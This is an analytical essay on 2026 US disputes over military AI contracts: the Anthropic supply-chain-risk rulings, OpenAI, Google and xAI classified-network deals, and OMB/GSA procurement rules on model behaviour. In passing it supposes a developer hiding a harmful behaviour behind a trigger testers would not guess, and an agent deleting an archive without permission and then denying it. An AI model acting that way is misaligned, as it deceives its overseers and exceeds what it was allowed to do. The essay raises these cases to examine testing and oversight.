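Judge Henderson read the same list differently. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deception, and the law's history supported her. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

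The statute's wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others might not require malice. But if "manipulate" covers any way of controlling a product, for any reason, it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage separately. The list also begins with "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function", which would normally suggest that the rest of it covers similar conduct.

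The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It agreed that the company's statements were protected speech but found "no causal connection" between them and the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In its view, Hegseth had reacted to the failed negotiations. It excused the lack of advance notice on grounds of urgency, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It also noted that Anthropic's later response had not changed Hegseth's mind.

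| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | A person |
| Final verb in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Can open contract terms be a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Negotiations had failed |
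| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The difference in wording may allow both readings of the statutes to stand, but it can't reconcile the findings on retaliation, because those concern the same officials' motives in the same week. The timing does little to settle those motives, since Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the Pentagon's terms and publicly criticized them. The wording of Michael's memorandum makes it hard to believe that the criticism played no part. The majority's position would have been stronger if it had held that Hegseth would have acted even without the criticism.

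### Who controls a deployed model

Neither court relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude on a Pentagon system and change it. Michael had made this claim in a 17 March declaration, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that access to the deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". Judge Lin treated the change in argument as a sign that the Pentagon had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards.

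The remaining issue was Anthropic's influence before delivery. The D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In California, the government had raised only refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which did not involve Claude Gov. The appeals court also gave weight to Anthropic's doubts about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy.

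The majority has a point that training lets a developer affect what a model does on the battlefield without any connection to it. If Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a type of request, Claude may refuse it months later on a network that Anthropic can't reach, with nobody at the company aware of it. Anthropic calls the deployed model "static", which means that this tendency to refuse will not change, and it may be exactly what the Pentagon objects to.

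Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon chooses what to install. It can reject a replacement model that does badly in its tests and keep the old version in the meantime. Officials had also audited the Anthropic technology already in use, and the government did not claim that the audit had found anything wrong.

Judge Lin's conclusion depends on how good the tests are. They should reveal a refusal that occurs often, but a rare one may not appear in a few thousand prompts. A developer that wanted to hide a harmful behaviour could also make it depend on a trigger the testers would never guess. She found that the government, which had to justify its decision, had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss such problems, but she did not find that the tests would catch them.

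Even serious doubts about testing would apply to other developers as well as Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so OpenAI, Google and xAI could also hide something in their models. The Pentagon's only remaining reason to treat Anthropic differently was that it no longer trusted the company.

### What the appeals ruling means for other developers

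A developer might train its model to refuse all help with nerve agents. If a Pentagon laboratory that designs protective equipment then asked how a particular agent passes through a filter, the model would decline. The developer would have acted openly and for a good reason, but it would still have "declined to grant or allow" a function, and on the D.C. Circuit's reading its reason does not matter. If the Pentagon considered the refusal an unreasonable obstacle, it could try to treat the developer as a supply-chain risk.

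The government would still have to show more than one refusal. The secretary has to find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and a developer willing to supply a version without the refusal would have a good argument against exclusion. But this requirement may give developers little protection. The majority quickly dismissed Anthropic's argument that Hegseth had other options, although he could have ended the contract and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

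A customer's agreement to restrictions also does not protect a developer. The Pentagon had used Claude under Anthropic's limits for about two years while praising its performance. The department then changed its policy, and within days it was treating those same limits as a national security threat.

The ruling creates a difficulty for models that act as agents. A government buyer may want an agent to stop when a task exceeds its permissions, and could make this an alignment condition in the contract. But in an emergency, the same behaviour might prevent an officer from taking lawful action. The buyer and the developer should therefore specify which refusals the government wants and who can override them. They should also agree on how to test this before delivery, because it is much harder to describe a safeguard as manipulation by the supplier if the Pentagon has requested and tested it.

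Developers may instead learn from the dispute to keep quiet. Part of the Pentagon's case was that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic did not try to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection. A developer that notices a weakness in its model after delivery ought to be able to ask what the model is being used for, but it may hesitate if the question could later be used as evidence of hostility. The Pentagon would then lose warnings that its own testers can't easily replace.

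Lawyers who advise contractors expect the ruling to reach well beyond AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send unprotected employees into a war zone, or whether a cloud provider would become one by threatening to cut off a customer that does not pay. The National Law Review describes section 4713 as a potential tool against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. The court did not rule on these possible consequences or order any developer to remove a safeguard. It decided a case about one supplier at the beginning of a war, and it deferred heavily to the Pentagon.

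More immediately, contractors whose agreements include the standard clauses under the 2018 act may have to identify where they use Claude in government work, report it, and remove it if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether this covers ordinary office tasks depends on the contract. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if fully restored, could cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That estimate included the wider bans that Judge Lin has since struck down, so the surviving designation alone should cost less.

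### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also cites the ruling's conflict with Judge Lin's decision and the 2018 law's requirement that a supplier receive notice and a chance to respond.

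The government opposed the petition on 18 November. It told the court that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This is hard to accept because two federal courts have disagreed about whether a supplier's openly stated terms can make it a security risk, and every developer that sells to the Pentagon has an interest in the answer.

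Full-court rehearings are rare, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks one is likely here because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

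## The classified-network agreements signed by OpenAI, Google, xAI and others

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. xAI had made a similar agreement earlier that week, Google followed in April, and on 1 May the Pentagon announced a larger group of suppliers. All of these companies accepted some version of an all-lawful-uses clause. OpenAI has published some of its clauses and reporters have described parts of Google's contract, but most of the other terms are secret.

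### What OpenAI published

OpenAI named three "red lines" for its work with the Pentagon: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the clauses meant to enforce them. The first clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". Most of the others refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies.

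*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that these references leave much of the interpretation to the Pentagon. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, contrasts them with the explicit prohibitions that Anthropic reportedly wanted to enforce itself. If an officer wants to use OpenAI's model for something that might be unlawful, the Pentagon's lawyers decide whether it is. OpenAI can disagree, but probably only after the officer has used the model.

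The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. This left open the loophole Anthropic had objected to, which allows mass surveillance using data the government can lawfully buy. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could make lawful surveillance possible.

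OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the clause on 2 March. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. The amendment therefore seems to do more than restate the law. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026) wrote that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

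Two phrases could still weaken the new clause. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might limit the prohibition to surveillance that is already illegal. The word "intentionally" may also exclude incidental surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts and the answer included detailed profiles of a dozen Americans, the Pentagon could say that it was not trying to monitor them. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or setting procedures for handling them.

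The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. OpenAI says that serving them would require a new agreement. This limit is easier to check than the surveillance clause because it depends on who uses the model rather than why.

### Directive 3000.09 and the value of restating a rule

The weapons clause relies on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive, as quoted in Warren's letter, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and Warren notes that no law does either.

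OpenAI's contract says that the Pentagon will not use the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not restrict it. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" may not count as requiring human control. Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides which level is appropriate.

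The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing in realistic environments before the military deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This is close to an evaluation condition, but the Pentagon has to do the testing, and the published text neither entitles OpenAI to see the results nor makes any payment depend on them.

Restating a rule in a contract can still be useful. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and a supplier normally has no standing to complain if officials ignore it. If the rule is in the contract, breaking it also breaches the contract, and OpenAI may then be able to terminate. The clause could also preserve the old rule if the directive changes. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen the limits on its models.

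The published wording only partly supports this claim. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests the parties meant that version. The sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", which could mean whatever policy is in force at the time. The unpublished part of the contract may make clear which was meant.

The question matters because Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an update of the directive. Suppose the new version dropped the testing requirement for small drones. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon would still have to test those drones before using OpenAI's models in them, but it might be free to use Grok in them without testing. If OpenAI is wrong, its protection would disappear along with the requirement. OpenAI and the Pentagon could also agree to amend the clause, and OpenAI might find it hard to refuse after what happened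 to Anthropic.

### Safeguards that the developer keeps

OpenAI puts more weight on technical controls than on the contract's wording. Its "safety stack" includes classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and can flag or block them. The company says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, can update the classifiers and will not supply a model without safety training. Anthropic relied on its usage policy for Claude Gov, and Claude Gov's monitor could not intervene.

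A technical safeguard such as a classifier has an advantage over a contract term because it can stop a request, while the term takes effect only after someone discovers a breach. Tech Policy Press published an argument that such limits could back up the Pentagon's own oversight, since redundant safety systems can make operations more reliable. But a classifier might also block a lawful request at a bad moment, or miss unlawful surveillance because each prompt looks harmless.

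The safeguards are harder to maintain on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the public internet. When OpenAI notices a new kind of misuse on its commercial service, it can update a classifier remotely, but on an air-gapped network someone has to bring the update in by a route the Pentagon approves. Prompts and alerts stay on the network, where only people with security clearances can read them. If the Pentagon delayed an update or withheld the logs, OpenAI could be unable to repair or check a safeguard that it nominally controls.

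OpenAI says its system will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It does not explain how alerts would reach the company or who could shut the model down. The answers may be in the contract papers that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act and described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). An amendment dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it.

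The same amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Their stated job is to help government staff install and use the system. OpenAI also says that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but it does not say that they can approve or stop a particular use. An engineer might well be the first outsider to notice a breach, but if the details were classified, the engineer could not lawfully share them with an OpenAI executive without clearance.

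OpenAI also argues that running its models only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon. This is a good argument for a drone that must keep working after losing its radio link, but a weaker one for a connected weapon, since a model in a distant data centre could choose the target and send the coordinates. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running on classified networks, was generating proposed targets in the war with Iran. People may have reviewed every proposal, but the model's location did not guarantee that they did.

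It is also unclear what happens if OpenAI's safeguards block a lawful use. The contract permits all lawful purposes, and in his January strategy Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this language could reasonably cover technical safeguards too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". OpenAI's position became riskier in September, when the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier's open refusal to allow a function can count as manipulation.

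### The disputed clause on refusals

The Pentagon at one point asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the phrase in a version of the contract labelled P00003. This would have been an alignment condition requiring more compliance, whereas most proposed alignment conditions would require more caution.

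OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it from the final contract. But The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the executed contract. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

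The signed paper does not prove that OpenAI accepted the phrase, because two drafts could have had the same label. But the Pentagon clearly wanted it, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. The released text is heavily redacted and does not show whether the Pentagon meant to measure refusals or what would have happened if the model refused too often.

### What OpenAI can do after a breach

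OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but this could not undo surveillance that had already taken place. The government might also try to keep using the model after termination. According to the Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement, because commanders depended on it heavily.

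OpenAI's other remedies depend on the type of contract, which Tillipman could not determine in March because OpenAI had not disclosed it. The papers released in September treat the classified deployment as an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. The entry *HQ08832590012* in HigherGov's database of federal contracts lists that agreement as an "other transaction" with an extended end date of June 2027.

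Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that objects must usually keep working and seek compensation later under the Contract Disputes Act. That act does not cover other transaction agreements such as OpenAI's, so OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated, which it has not published. They may include a quick way to resolve disputes, or only the right to end the agreement.

### Google and xAI

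Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April to allow classified use of its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. Most of what is known about the terms comes from The Information, a technology news site, relayed by other outlets.

Google's contract reportedly says that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. If the contract itself uses "should", the wording is weaker than OpenAI's "shall not". The oversight condition may also apply to both uses, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it. Google's public statement, quoted by 9to5Google, has the same ambiguity.

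Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to wording quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. It must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's claim of "full discretion" over its safeguards. An adjustment could be sensible if, for example, a filter meant for the public blocked a question about treating blast injuries. But if the reports are right, Google has agreed in advance to help loosen its safeguards, and no known term requires anyone to retest the model afterwards.

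Almost 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal. A similar protest in 2018 led Google to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but this time its leaders went ahead with the deal (Fortune, 2026). The company can still turn down particular projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. That decision did not limit how the Pentagon may use Gemini once it has the model.

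Even less is known about xAI, which is now part of Musk's SpaceX. No report describes any restriction on surveillance or weapons in its February agreement. Altman told his staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want," but this was a rival's guess. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received on xAI or Google, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

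The 2025 prototype agreements gave all four developers, including Anthropic, some responsibility for warning the Pentagon about risks. They had to brief officials on how their models performed and take part in "risk forecasting" exercises about future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. Developers know things about their next models that the Pentagon does not, but they also hope to sell those models to the Pentagon, so their briefings are a poor substitute for independent tests.

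### The agreements of May 2026

Press reports on 1 May named seven suppliers, and the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The Pentagon promised "lawful operational use" but mentioned no safety terms. As evidence of progress, it reported that 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil portal, a figure that does not measure how well the tools work.

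Reports on Google's contract suggest that its terms differ from OpenAI's, although The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer those terms to every developer, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon did. An unnamed source in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) said that the agreement with one company, which the source did not name, called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously and required uses consistent with constitutional rights.

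Nvidia and Reflection, a startup it backs, make open models, which customers can run and modify themselves. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that this helps the military inspect a model and adapt it to defense work. The Pentagon would not have to worry about a supplier withdrawing such a model, but it could also train the model to stop refusing requests without asking anyone. The Pentagon or its integrator would then be responsible for almost all prevention and testing. Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed, and described its agreement as a "shared understanding".

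Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical and how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given task. She asked him to answer by 20 July, and it is unclear whether he did.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for using several suppliers. Emil Michael told CNBC that relying on only one would have been irresponsible. But using several also weakens each supplier's bargaining power, because the department can give a disputed task to a company with looser terms.

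### Is a contract the right place for these rules?

Tillipman calls this system "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. An agreement binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it without a public hearing. OpenAI's surveillance clause changed within days, after criticism from employees and a boycott by users, and Altman announced the new wording on X. That change improved the clause, but a later one could weaken it and might not be announced.

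*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's January strategy, argues that the all-lawful-uses clause shifts risk management from suppliers to the government. But the strategy treats testing and evaluation as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. The Pentagon could therefore be taking on more responsibility for safety while doing less testing and evaluation.

The main reply is that Congress has not offered an alternative. Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. *AI policy's new power center* (Axios, 2026) points out that without regulation, the Pentagon's terms can become de facto rules for the industry. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes bind the Pentagon regardless of its contracts, but they leave gaps. OpenAI's amendment on purchased data may cover one of those gaps, and removing it on principle would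 leave Americans with less protection until Congress acted.

An essay in Lawfare argues that only legislation can create limits that survive a change of supplier or president. The May agreements strengthen this argument, since a strict clause in one contract does little if seven other companies can do the same work. Contracts are still useful in the meantime, and would be more so if the Pentagon published their safety terms. It has good reason to hide how a classifier works, because an adversary could use the details to get around it, but much less reason to hide whether a contract prohibits mass surveillance. Members of Congress cannot judge whether a new law is needed without knowing the terms of existing contracts.

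| Supplier | Permitted uses | Limits on surveillance and weapons | Who controls the safeguards | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | OpenAI, by its own account | Some clauses published; oversight section redacted |
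| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Neither use without appropriate human oversight | Google, but it must help adjust them on request | Terms reported, not published |
| xAI (SpaceX) | All lawful uses | None known | Unknown | Main clause reported; the rest secret |
| Nvidia and Reflection | Lawful operational use | Unknown | The Pentagon can modify open models itself | Announcement and brief statements |
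| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | Lawful operational use | Unknown | Unknown | Announcement only |

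## Purchasing rules on model behaviour: the GSA clause and the truthfulness and neutrality requirement

Since December 2025, US civilian agencies have had to write requirements on truthfulness and political neutrality into new contracts for language models. A GSA clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 also lets the government test the models it has bought and suspend their use. Neither rule sets a minimum score for models or requires AI agents to stay within their permissions.

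### Truthfulness and neutrality

President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government in July 2025. Five months later the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned it into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04. In that memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) sets out two principles.

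The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model asked for facts or analysis to answer truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into those answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a developer could presumably keep a slanted instruction in a system prompt that users can read.

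Both principles become alignment conditions once an agency puts them in a contract, but truthfulness is easier to check. If an employee asks when a law took effect, the answer is right or wrong. Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so there is no agreed answer to check against, and a fair summary may look partisan to readers on either side. Vought mentions testing neutrality with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for the best case for each party's tax plan and compare the length, tone and care of the two answers. This can show that a model favours one party. But if one plan rests on a false claim, a model that treats both equally is neutral but less truthful.

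Truthfulness is also not quite the same as honesty. A model can repeat an error from its training data without trying to mislead anyone, but an agent that hides its actions is trying to mislead. Suppose an agent deletes an archive without permission. If an employee asks about the archive and the agent denies deleting it, the agent has broken the truth-seeking principle, because the employee asked for a fact. If nobody asks, the agent's silence probably does not break the principle. In either case, the principle does not cover the deletion itself.

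M-26-04 covers any language model an agency buys, however the agency deploys or modifies it. It does not cover models under free open-source licences or AI that a contractor uses only for its own administration, though agencies should still check the open-source models before use. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts, such as the 2025 OneGov deals, where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

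The Pentagon has to apply the principles in its ordinary systems, but OMB only encourages agencies to apply them in national security systems. For those systems, Vought refers agencies to other policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. These policies mostly govern what officials do with AI and contain few terms for suppliers.

### What the vendor has to supply

An agency must ask every vendor for four things:

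- the acceptable use policy, which is OMB's name for a usage policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training, known risks and benchmark scores
- guides and other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles

For riskier uses, such as a public-facing chatbot, an agency can also request the system prompt, a description of what the filters block, the vendor's own bias tests, and the model's scores for honesty and accuracy. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy a foreign regulator. A reseller or integrator may have to disclose any classifiers, instructions or further training it added.

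Vought acknowledges that a reseller can often supply only what the developer is willing to share. He also advises agencies not to demand especially sensitive material such as model weights.

Vendors that must report a score do not have to meet a minimum score. In Lawfare, Merve Hickok criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny. She is right about self-evaluation, since an agency can meet the minimum requirement by collecting documents that the developer wrote about its own model. DeepSeek's flattering scores for its own V4 Pro model showed the danger of this. In OMB's defence, many small agencies could not run good tests themselves, and better-equipped agencies can do more than the minimum.

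Vought tells agencies to describe the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which is meant to let an agency terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation the agency has identified. Termination for default is more serious than an ordinary cancellation because it puts the blame on the contractor and can leave it owing money. A single false answer would not be enough to justify it, and a vendor that makes a reasonable attempt at a fix can probably keep its contract.

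The requirements that Vought lists as material appear to be the documents, rather than the two principles. An agency that copied his wording closely could therefore have a clearer right to terminate a contract over a missing model card than over a model that often gives false answers.

### The tests agencies must run themselves

OMB had already issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. They contain the strictest testing duties for civilian agencies, although the White House (2025) presented them as a way to adopt AI faster and cut "unnecessary bureaucracy".

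*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) applies these duties to high-impact uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An agency's use of a model to help decide disability claims would normally qualify. Before deployment, the agency must test the system under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits, data and risks. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep a human in charge and give people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot inspect a private model can test it by sending it questions and studying the answers. If a use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop it or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer.

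Agencies are more likely to find a harmful failure through these tests than through the documents required under M-26-04, because they try the model on realistic work. But M-25-21 puts the duty to test on the agency, much as Biden's framework did for national security agencies. A failed test can stop the agency from using the model while the supplier loses nothing.

M-25-22 is meant to connect the two by making agencies think about testing when they write the contract. It directs them to include terms that let them monitor and evaluate the system, protect their data and move to another vendor. It also directs them to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features. Each agency works out the details itself, so a vendor's obligations depend on how well the agency's staff draft and negotiate.

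### The Pentagon's templates

On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard language for applying M-26-04. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that the AI's answers appear to violate the principles. The requirements also cover subcontractors that help provide the AI, and the department can treat a refusal to correct a violation as a breach of a material term.

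The guidance has three attachments. One guides the office that needs the AI in choosing which documents to request, another contains language for the solicitation, and the third has terms for the contract. Officials can adapt all three to the complexity and risk of a purchase, but they must still comply with the two principles. One office could ask for detailed evaluation results, for example, while another asks only for the four basic documents. It is unclear how the templates treat national security systems, or whether they apply to "other transactions", the type of agreement the Pentagon has used with frontier developers.

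Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports that the language is so broad that officials could apply it unevenly, and that it could deter smaller contractors. A large developer can have lawyers argue over whether an answer was neutral, but a startup selling its first product to the Army might decide the contract is not worth the trouble.

The Pentagon had already made neutrality a goal in Hegseth's January strategy, which barred models with ideological "tuning" and called for "model objectivity". *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticizes the department for making objectivity a primary purchasing criterion without defining it. In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Mark Dalton asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to strike first. An analyst would want the model to be accurate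 and to indicate uncertainty, and the truth-seeking principle already covers both.

A vague neutrality standard can also turn a dispute about safety into one about bias. Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, as saying that Claude had a "policy bias". He did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with it because he did not trust what it might produce. He gave no example of a biased answer in those remarks. If officials can infer bias from a developer's usage policy, the developer may be unable to show that its model is neutral, however well the model performs.

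In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on national security AI, Trump asked for models that are reliable, steerable and controllable. These conditions would be more useful for an agent than neutrality, but their effect will depend on clauses that officials have yet to write. Nand Mulchandani, formerly the CIA's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the memorandum guides negotiators but "depends on the contract you write". It is unclear whether the Pentagon has prepared standard clauses on these qualities.

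### GSA's draft of March 2026

GSA published its own draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic. It would have given civilian agencies an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. This was close to the all-lawful-uses clause that Anthropic had just refused.

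GSA also wanted to bar AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". This was another alignment condition, but it required less caution, like the "minimal refusal rates" the Pentagon had proposed to OpenAI. Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or change its weights. A developer could therefore apparently have kept refusals it had trained into its model, but would have had to remove a separate filter that enforced the same rule, even though employees using the system could not have told the two kinds of refusal apart.

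The prime contractor was responsible for ensuring that any other company that owned or ran the AI followed the clause. A small reseller would therefore have been responsible for Google's or OpenAI's compliance, even though it had little power over either company.

The contractor or developer had to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and send daily updates until it had resolved the problem. GSA used the definition of an incident in federal information-security law, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and breaches of security rules. An agent's unauthorized deletion of an archive would probably have counted as an incident, but a false statement about a claimant's medical history would not have.

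A separate term required the contractor to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakened the model's guardrails, increased bias or made its answers less truthful. But the seven days began only when the contractor identified the problem, and by then an agency might have used the changed model for weeks. GSA tried to reduce this risk by asking contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer each new major version alongside the old one for at least 30 days. An agency could then have compared the two before losing the old one.

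The most important terms for safety allowed the government to run automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks, on the system as its employees used it. The contractor had to provide the tools for this. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chose. Testing the finished system could also have caught faults that an integrator had introduced.

GSA could have kept its questions secret, which would have prevented developers from training their models on them. But secrecy would also have made it hard for a contractor to challenge a mistaken result or find the cause of a real fault. GSA could have reduced this problem by sharing only a sample of the questions.

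Under the draft, the government could suspend use of a system that performed badly until the contractor had dealt with the problem. If the government terminated the contract over the truthfulness and neutrality principles, for example because a model gave politically slanted answers, the contractor could also have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system. Trump's 2025 order had called for such a term. The draft attached no such charge to other kinds of failure, so this term would not have made a supplier pay for the removal of an agent that destroyed records.

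### Why GSA revised the clause

Suppliers thought the March draft was too broad. It covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and banned any component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled. Mint, citing the Financial Times, also reported concern that the draft could conflict with the EU's Digital Services Act, because it required contractors to disclose whether they had altered a model to comply with foreign rules.

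GSA published a revised draft of the clause on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the draft dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" licence. It would also require the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating its contract for cause. The withdrawn licence had included the rule against refusals, and it is unclear whether any of that rule survived.

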